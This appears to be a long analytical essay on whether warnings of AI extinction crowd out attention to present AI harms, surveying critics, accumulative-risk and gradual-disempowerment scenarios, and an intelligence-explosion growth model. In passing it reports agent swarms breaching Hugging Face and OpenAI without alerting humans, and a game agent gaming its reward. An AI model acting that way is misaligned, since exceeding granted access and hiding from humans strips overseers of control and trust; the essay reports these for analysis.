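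Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the same complaint in November 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he was worried about "1,000 other things" that were already going to happen, including the effect on jobs. He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help their workers rather than replace them, and he fears that nobody will be able to discuss such policies if the whole conversation is about everyone dying. This problem is urgent by Bostrom's own test, because employers are choosing how to use AI now, and a policy that arrives after they have reorganised their firms will achieve much less.

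*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this objection as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

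They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. They also point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose, and AI ethics organisations kept receiving funds.

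This is a good answer to the claim that present harms have dropped out of sight, but a weaker one to the claim that they receive less attention than they otherwise would. If interest in discrimination by AI rose by 20 per cent in a year but would have risen by 50 per cent without heavy newspaper coverage of extinction, there would have been crowding out even though searches increased. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that coverage, but researchers have run experiments to test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms.

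Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to spend money removing prejudiced text from training data, while someone worried about a machine seizing power may think that a waste. Even if the public can worry about both problems, a laboratory has a limited budget. The modest version of the objection, that attention to extinction sometimes takes resources from other work, is therefore plausible. How much it takes, and whether it also brings new attention to AI's other problems, are factual questions that arguments about the nature of attention cannot settle.

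Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, raises a different objection. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argued that waiting for a danger that also includes the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until they reach that person. The search figures don't bear on this objection, because waiting would be unfair even if total attention to present harms were growing. But the objection applies only to people who want to wait, and a person can fear extinction without wanting to delay help for anyone.

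Jecker and colleagues also compare AI with other dangers. They find it plausible that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential risks, and think it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about those. But they give no estimates, whereas Ord did and ranked AI well above nuclear war. They are less gloomy than some other critics and want people to weigh AI's possible benefits too, mentioning halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics that researchers found with its help.

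### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her research on racial and social bias in AI. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) presents her view that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk advertise their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable those systems are. She believes they are lobbying to regulate themselves so that no one can hold them liable under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

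In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the left-wing writer Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings also encourage an arms race, since a government that believes AI is that powerful will want to have it before China does.

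David Sacks, an investor who advises Donald Trump on AI, also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. As The Nation explains the charge, the big companies want to frighten politicians into passing regulations that would protect them from new competitors. Gebru, by contrast, thinks the companies want to escape the law. A company could want both light duties for itself and high costs for newcomers, but anyone who makes the accusation should say which rules the fear has produced.

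Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. AI is already unpopular in the United States, politicians have used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses, and a pause would hurt companies that need to grow quickly to justify their valuations before they go public. The article notes that individual employees can benefit from speaking up, through podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but holds that this doesn't make their warnings false.

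Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks. But AI executives may have a motive to emphasize danger that tobacco executives lacked, because a system capable of outwitting humanity might appeal to investors, while a deadlier cigarette is not a better product. Warnings about such a system can also alarm voters, so neither a rising valuation nor a hostile law shows what the speaker intended.

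Having a motive to make an argument does not make the argument wrong. Good and Bostrom described the danger long before today's AI companies could profit from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop those companies' most ambitious work. The critics' suspicion also applies to their academic opponents. Risto Uuk, who wrote the reply to the distraction argument with six others, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the appeal for a ban on superintelligence. His affiliation is a reason to check the reply's reasoning carefully.

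Some people who warn of existential risk also take present harms seriously. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira interviews Alex Turner, who said he left the company because its contract with the Pentagon had no binding restrictions against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. He complained that people well known inside Google for caring about AI ethics largely failed to act, a charge that critics of the industry might also make. His case cannot show how common this combination is, but it does show that someone can fear a future catastrophe and still give up a job over a present wrong.

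In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the effects of automated decisions, make the charge of self-interest more precise. They argue that superintelligence is a convenient worry for a company. If people keep control of AI, the company's profits are safe, and if they lose control, profits no longer matter. A discrimination claim could cost the company money much sooner. This explains why a company might prefer to talk about extinction in general terms. But if governments believed the warnings, they might impose a ban or a long pause, which would cost the company money well before any machine took over.

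The complaint is strongest when it concerns who writes the rules. Jecker and colleagues call it a conflict of interest when the public relies for ethical guidance on companies that make money from AI. Anyone who accepts that AI is an existential threat should agree, because companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves when their product might kill everyone. Hooker makes the same point to executives who have called for a slowdown, arguing that they can't say everyone needs to stop and also that they alone are responsible enough to continue.

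### Whether the ideology discredits the fear

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the wish to build AGI, and much of the fear of it, to a group of ideologies they named TESCREAL in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are different forms of the hope that humans will use technology to transform themselves or their future. Rationalism here means an online movement to improve human reasoning, centred at first on Yudkowsky's writing.

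Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve the human stock and treated many people as inferior. They believe racism, contempt for disabled people and other prejudices have survived in the effort to build AGI. They say this helps explain why AI companies harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while claiming to benefit humanity. On this view, people who promise utopia through AGI and people who warn of extinction are less opposed than they seem, because both treat AGI as the most important thing in history.

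The history helps explain why a small circle came to care so much about AGI. But it can't show whether a machine would resist correction, just as the history of eugenics can't show whether a statistical method that eugenicists invented gives correct results. The label also groups people who want opposite policies. Someone who hopes AGI will let humanity spread through the galaxy may want to build it as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid it.

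Jecker and colleagues criticise both the ideology's content and its supporters. They quote a 2022 *Time* article that described the typical effective altruist as a white, university-educated man in his twenties living in North America or Europe. People with similar lives may mistake their own outlook for that of all humanity. In many traditions outside the West, moral reasoning starts from a person's ties to family and community, while the utilitarian thinking behind longtermism requires impartial concern for everyone. The African ethic of ubuntu, for example, may allow some partiality towards people now alive. But Jecker and colleagues also cite an account of African philosophy in which past, present and future generations belong to one community, which could be a strong reason to prevent extinction.

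Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to the longtermist arithmetic. They say it implies that no wrong done to people today can outweigh even a 1 per cent chance of extinction. They add that the 1 per cent is only someone's opinion, because nobody has observed thousands of civilisations building AGI and recorded how many survived. The calculation also leaves out rights that others may not violate for the sake of a larger total, though it looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction.

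The crowding-out objection is a serious one against ranking problems by their effect on the very long-run future, and Thorstad's work supports part of it. But Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on prevention shows that the argument for taking the threat seriously doesn't depend on the long-run future. A defender of human rights could also object that the risk is imposed without consent, whatever probability she assigns to it.

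Refusing to estimate probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. A government that spends nothing on a danger has in effect judged it small. Müller and Spielkamp themselves suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, leave countries unable to cooperate, and so lead to the collapse of civilisation. They call this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This comparison is also a personal judgement about something without precedent, and they admit that testing for bias between the two pathways would take further research.

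They accept that future people matter morally and that highly capable AI brings long-term risks. They object to making AGI the sole focus, and to a method that, in their view, can never treat a present harm as comparably important. This is a strong reply to the most demanding form of the priority claim, but it does not challenge the threat claim.

### Who counts as an expert

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for treating Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they had helped to build the technology. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The press greets people from the industry with amazement whether they promote AI or warn about it, but ignores the industry's critics or invites them only as token sceptics.

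In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, says he thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. But he defends Coxon against personal attacks and values Coxon's testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, since Coxon spent about three years at the two companies. He considers other things Coxon says speculative or outside Coxon's expertise.

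This distinction matters because the six premises behind the threat claim call for different kinds of expertise. An engineer who trains AI systems is well placed to judge whether present methods give a system the goals its makers intend. But whether a hostile machine could defeat humanity also depends on biology, military defence and how governments behave in a crisis, and people who train AI have no special knowledge of those. Swoboda and colleagues observe that even within computer science, leading figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

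The AI Now Institute says that enthusiasm for AGI makes technical people look like experts on everything. It cites a paper in *Nature* in which researchers said that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for missing systematic errors. The institute wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents to have a say over facial recognition in classrooms. In its view, stories about AGI transforming work treat workers as passive, even though they know a great deal about how the change could be done well.

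The people who write ethical guidance on AI also come from a small part of the world. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found 84 AI ethics documents, more than a third of them from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. They also quote Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argue that regulators need research on "real harms, not glorified press releases about existential risks". Bender and Hanna mention discrimination in housing, criminal justice and healthcare, and hate speech in languages other than English, which few people at an American company may be able to read.

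Money gives some people more access to lawmakers than others. Müller and Spielkamp report that a fellowship from Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows how a funder can gain access to lawmakers, but not that the fellowship changed what the senators did.

People harmed by AI know things that engineers do not, and they have a right to be heard about rules that will govern their lives. This part of the critics' case doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Even if AGI were certain to be dangerous, people would still have to decide who should bear the burden of preventing a catastrophe. But a nurse can't tell from her work on a ward whether a future machine would deceive its makers, and sceptical linguists and frightened engineers alike need evidence about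 that. Prospect says that the real argument against the warnings is about their framing, not their numbers. A better framing would bring in more people without reducing the danger.

### Whether "AGI" is too vague

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", meaning that the idea is so abstract, and its promised power so complete, that AGI takes priority over every other goal by default. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. He didn't have to explain how AGI would do this, whereas someone proposing a new kind of solar panel would have to say what it cost and how much electricity it produced.

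Gebru and Torres argue that the same vagueness makes it impossible to show that AGI is safe. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, and a program that reads X-rays because they know what a correct reading is. But no one can list all the conditions under which a system meant to do everything has to work. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. This may be the best argument in their paper, and it doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. It also resembles an argument made by people who fear extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence partly because they think no test could show in advance that it was safe.

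The vagueness of "AGI" is less of a problem for the claim that AI poses an existential threat than for the companies' promises. Carlsmith avoided the term by defining his APS systems by their abilities. Some routes to disaster don't involve a general system. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any previously known. Anyone worried about that needs to know what the program can do, not whether it counts as AGI.

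Müller and Spielkamp also complain that people who talk about AGI treat it as inevitable. Policy is then limited to preparing for its arrival, and citizens never get to ask whether they want it. This is a fair description of much of what companies say, though it fits the pessimists badly. Müller and Spielkamp cite an article by Yudkowsky as an example of pessimistic determinism, but in its title he calls on people to shut AI development down, which would make no sense if he thought they had no choice.

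The term causes trouble when something important depends on whether AGI has arrived. The AI Now Institute mentions an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Because that definition depends on profit, it could include a popular chatbot but exclude a machine that took control of the world before earning any money. A law that applied only to AGI would give companies a reason to argue about the definition for years. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by naming the abilities that worry them, such as designing weapons or choosing whom to bomb, and some of those abilities already exist.

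## Positions that reject the choice between extinction and present harms

People who argue about crowding out usually treat extinction and present harms as competing for the same attention and money. Others reject that choice, for different reasons. Some think present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Some think the warnings of extinction are wrong, but that society is badly prepared for other disasters that AI could make worse. Some object to the labels that separate the two sides, and some would divide the work between the two problems.

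### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that a sudden, large-scale event would cause it, such as a superintelligence seizing control. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions would build up and leave society less able to recover from shocks, until an event that people could once have survived caused a permanent collapse. She compares this accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

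Kasirzadeh argues that most writing on existential risk from AI has considered only decisive catastrophes. In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event. This is partly a choice of wording, because humanity could lose its potential as completely over fifty years as in a day. But someone who starts from Ord's wording may not look for slower ways this could happen.

Kasirzadeh's method comes from systems analysis, the study of how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to the others. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, and the failure of one power station can overload others nearby. She imagines a world in 2040 where deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals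 use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve. For example, a blackout is more dangerous if nobody believes the government's instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), people would lose influence over the economy, culture and politics at the same time. AI would replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. It would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might exploit their weaknesses. It would also run the state effectively, but without democratic participation. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with the collapse of society, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that might function very well but no longer serve people.

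A chain of this kind can begin with an ordinary harm, such as a company replacing its clerks with AI because its competitors have done so. Other companies follow, and later replace their managers too. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxing AI companies instead of workers. It also hands its own work to AI, from paying benefits to policing, because AI is faster and cheaper. People are now poorer and less influential, but they can still vote, strike and change the law. They fail to do so, perhaps because propaganda keeps them from agreeing about what is wrong. Eventually they lose control permanently, without any AI having seized it, because a strike would stop nothing and nobody could switch the systems off without cutting off food and electricity.

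The claim that most needs evidence is that people would not reverse course while they still could. Companies already replace workers with software, and governments already buy AI, but it is much less clear that whole societies would let this continue until they were helpless.

Jedlička's main criticism is that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaves out the resistance that would slow it down. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's stronger protection for workers, for instance, might help it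 absorb job losses.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would become powerless without resisting, but it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also says that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution, which makes early resistance important. Researchers could study the disputed step on a small scale now by finding out how often governments and companies withdraw an AI system after it harms people, and whether withdrawal becomes rarer as they come to depend on the system.

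If the accumulative hypothesis is right, Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate omits part of the danger, because he did not count slow ways of losing control. People who work on harms in surveillance or employment would also be reducing existential risk, as Müller and Spielkamp suggested when they traced a path from human rights violations to collapse. But Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. A biased medical tool can kill patients without weakening civilisation. If people valued work on present harms only as protection against collapse, preventing such deaths would be a lower priority, and Whittaker's complaint about whose suffering counts would apply again.

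### Sincere warnings and mistaken forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They call AI "normal" because they think it will resemble earlier technologies. One of their main reasons is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. They had compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. In most of these, decision-makers still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is safety, since complex models are harder to understand.

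In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish argues that the disagreement is mainly about whether capability leads to power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think instead that even a highly capable model has little power until people connect it to something and let it act, so safety depends mostly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

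In the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation, they returned to the subject in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They complain that people treat the warnings of extinction as either true or a cynical trick, and that hardly anyone considers whether the warnings might be sincere but wrong. They also think the warnings are bad for AI safety, partly because of how the press covers them.

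Yet Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI safety community about a great deal. In 2019, before COVID-19, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments have ignored most of their advice. Narayanan and Kapoor think preparation for cyberattacks is even worse. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed attacks, because the losses could be far greater than insurers can absorb. The two even think Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents taking over the internet deserves study, and they accept Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk.

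Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the safety community about the remedy. In their view, AI amplifies dangers that already exist, so they object to treating AI-assisted biological weapons as an alignment problem. Vaccines and the wastewater monitoring in Shulman and Thornley's package work whether a person or a machine designed the virus. This is the best argument for resilience, the ability to withstand disasters and recover from them. Resilience would be worth having even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about superintelligence.

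Measures aimed only at superintelligence are riskier. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their position as being that drastic measures of this kind will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. If a government allowed only two companies to hold powerful models and superintelligence never arrived, the policy would have given those companies enormous power and deprived everyone else of useful tools.

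Given so much agreement about pandemics and cyberattacks, the safety movement has to decide whether to include only people who believe that AI might soon cause extinction, or also people like Narayanan and Kapoor, who want many of the same precautions for other reasons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how the field began with the idea that a few very clever people could save the world quietly, without asking anyone's permission. Secrecy made some sense when they feared starting a race, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did help inspire the founding of OpenAI. Secrecy makes less sense now that the movement wants laws, which need public support. But a broader movement would have a drawback for Yudkowsky and Soares, because people who think it is a mistake to worry about superintelligence are unlikely to campaign for a ban on it.

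Several critics, including the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, dispute the claim that AI will spread slowly. One reason to doubt it is that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China push people to adopt AI quickly. The 50 applications are also a narrow sample, because they all involve predictions about individuals. The Pentagon's use of AI in the war in Iran was neither slow nor cautious.

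A system might also be dangerous without spreading. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes how swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting humans. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the attack did no known harm to ordinary people, and it is far from a loss of control over the world. But it shows that capable systems can gain access that no institution approved.

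Oliviahelens concedes that they may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also describes some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. Such failures would weaken their confidence that machines will stay within human limits, but being wrong about persuasion would not make them wrong about how fast hospitals adopt AI.

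The hardest problem for their position is that resilience only helps if somebody survives to recover. If they are right and governments overreact, people lose years of useful technology and may give a few companies too much power. If they are wrong and governments only build resilience, humanity may not survive to correct the mistake. They also think governments neglected pandemics because voters reward spending on relief rather than preparation, and voters would have the same bias against spending on resilience to AI.

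### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Writers often call present harms "near-term" and extinction "long-term". Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that these labels combine four things: when the effects will come, how certain they are, how severe they would be, and what type of system would cause them. A harm can fit the "near-term" label in one of these respects and the "long-term" label in another. The drug-discovery program that generated possible chemical weapons was an existing system, but the harm those weapons could do is extreme, and nobody knows whether it will happen. A future AGI might put millions of people out of work without threatening anyone's survival. The carbon released in training today's models will affect the climate long after people have stopped using the models.

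Someone who says she cares about "near-term" risks might therefore mean that she distrusts speculation, or that she thinks people who are suffering now need help most urgently. The first reason would disappear if researchers found good evidence of a coming catastrophe, but the second might not.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to abandon labels such as "long-term" because forecasts have shortened. In 2020, an ambitious analysis by Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of about three decades until AI transformed the world. By 2024, many estimates were under ten years. Häggström thinks calling something "long-term" invites confusion when many leading experts expect it within the decade.

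For the same reason, he no longer likes to use longtermism in public debate, though he still thinks its core argument is sound. If AI may kill people alive today within a few years, an appeal to generations thousands of years away is unnecessary and might even make the danger seem less urgent. Shulman and Thornley reached a similar conclusion through cost-benefit analysis.

Someone who rejects the short forecasts can reply that "long-term" is still the right word. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect important changes to take decades. Even if everyone accepted a date of 2030, the difference in certainty would remain. The children in Minab are dead, whereas the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict has not happened and may never. Dropping the labels would make the dispute clearer, but people would still disagree about how much evidence a warning needs.

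Häggström also thinks the two camps should recognise a common opponent, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation and excessive caution will prevent AI from making people's lives better. He names Marc Andreessen, Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun. According to Texas Public Radio, the accelerationists have since acquired political power. Andreessen, fellow investor Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for pro-AI candidates and against people who want regulation. A law requiring companies to test models and report accidents could help both a patient facing a biased diagnosis and a person afraid of extinction, but the fund would probably oppose it.

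People have tried all three possible alliances. In a public debate in 2023, LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark over whether the existential risk was real. Torres instead uses the TESCREAL history to group safety researchers with accelerationists, and expects the safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment.

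Häggström once found that grouping absurd but now sees some merit in it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing to build AGI. Until about 2022, safety researchers mostly avoided even talking about slowing down. Torres is right that many of them would welcome a safe superintelligence, which Torres would not. But people who want different futures can support the same law, and their alliance could do a lot of good even if it ended when somebody solved alignment.

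Häggström closes with an appeal by the blogger Scott Alexander from December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Alexander said that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want machines to kill them have the same problem, because companies don't know how to control their systems. This is true when a chatbot insults someone against its maker's wishes, but not of the targeting systems in Gaza. Critics mainly concerned with what powerful people do with machines they can control therefore need other allies.

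### Dividing the work

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) proposes that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks, while research on alignment continues. It argues in part that work on urgent risks and work on alignment overlap. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI agent for collecting points in a computer race, and it circled to collect them instead of trying to win. Researchers who learn how to prevent this can fix a present fault, and may also learn something about systems that could do far more damage.

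The rest of the argument depends on timing. Brookings said in July 2025 that AI was not close to threatening people, and that there was no evidence that AI agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter a year later makes it unwise to assume that there is plenty of time, though it doesn't prove that AGI is near.

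This may be a reason to change the proportions, but not to give up dividing effort. Someone who accepted Soares's figure of 69 per cent could use the same reasoning to justify spending most of the money on preventing catastrophe. A government that starts with Brookings' proportions should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make it change them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) raise another objection in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They warn that if ethics researchers handle fairness, safety researchers handle alignment, and neither group asks how their work fits together, nobody may take responsibility for problems that involve both. They cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, so a team that looked only at toxicity would count such a method as a success despite the bias.

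They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from AI safety researchers and laboratories. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used these scores to sort the papers into four modes of engagement, leaving out 19 whose full text they could not find.

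| Mode | How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores it or mentions it in passing | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Places its concerns alongside the paper's own without debating them | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Debates disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
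| Radical confrontation | Rejects its assumptions or priorities | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from the ethics camp. But only 26 ethics papers confronted the safety field, far too few to call the ethics field hostile.

The figure for disengagement sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper can get the same score when its writers simply had no reason to discuss them. A mathematician who writes about noisy data may have nothing to say about AI ethics. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's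 explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the improvement is not independent evidence that the model's scores were right.

Their other main finding is that the two fields already study many of the same problems. Researchers in both want to understand how AI systems reach their answers, test the systems properly, teach them human values and prevent misuse, but they often ask different questions. If a bank's AI refuses someone a loan, an ethics researcher may ask whether the applicant can understand and challenge the decision. A safety researcher may study the same kind of model to learn whether people could monitor and control it. Like the earlier study of co-authorship, this one suggests that the two communities are largely separate, but it also identifies work they could share.

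Cooperation so far has mostly been about values. About 30 per cent of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers covers making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Only six papers from the three smaller groups discuss whether AI systems that are safe individually would be safe together. The lack of work on this question looks more serious after the attack on Hugging Face, in which many agents cooperated.

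Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't claim that bridging is always best. Sometimes confrontation is more useful, and separate communities may find things that a merged one would miss. They also leave out conflicts in which researchers in the two fields want incompatible things. For example, if a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, universities and poorer countries can use it without depending on the company, but so can someone who wants to make a weapon. Researchers from both fields could work out together who would benefit and who would be in danger, but somebody would still have to decide whether to publish the model.

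## Do the premises of the argument hold?

How much effort people should put into preventing a catastrophe depends partly on whether the argument for expecting one is sound. The argument has six premises, and critics have attacked all of them. The first is that people can build AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed this from the 1960s onwards, but Bales and colleagues point out that modern machine learning no longer uses many of the methods he criticised. Even Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to suppose that AI will come close to human intelligence, though he doubts the predictions about what would happen next.

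### How fast AI could improve itself

Defenders of the intelligence explosion expect AI to become far more intelligent than people. Chalmers described a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Some expect this to happen fast. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an unusual forecast needs unusually good evidence, because many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. For example, a model from 1960 implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026.

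Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent far more on research to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem and not from the researcher.

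Like Frey, he expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program, the whole program will never run more than ten times faster, however fast that part becomes. AI research also needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these a thousand times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits how much chips can improve, because the transistors in the best ones are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

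Finally, Thorstad argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance.

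A simple model shows how strong these objections have to be. Suppose that a system's capability depends on all the research done so far, and that AI does the research, so research effort is proportional to capability:

capability = (cumulative research)^r

Each doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the system doing the research is now twice as capable, which halves the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.71 times as long if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. The table starts both cases with a doubling that takes 12 months.

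| Doubling | Capability reached | Time for this doubling, r = 2 | Total time, r = 2 | Time for this doubling, r = 0.5 | Total time, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 4 times | 8.5 months | 20.5 months | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3rd | 8 times | 6 months | 26.5 months | 4 years | 7 years |
| 4th | 16 times | 4.2 months | 30.7 months | 8 years | 15 years |
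| 5th | 32 times | 3 months | 33.7 months | 16 years | 31 years |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 16 days | 39.7 months | 512 years | 1,023 years |

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. If r is 2, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, so the model must break down before then. If r is 0.5, they slow down so much that a person who saw the first doubling would probably not live to see the seventh.

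Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When r is 2, each doubling needs 41 per cent more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the researchers improve faster than the problem gets harder. Progress in this model explodes unless the research needed at least doubles each time.

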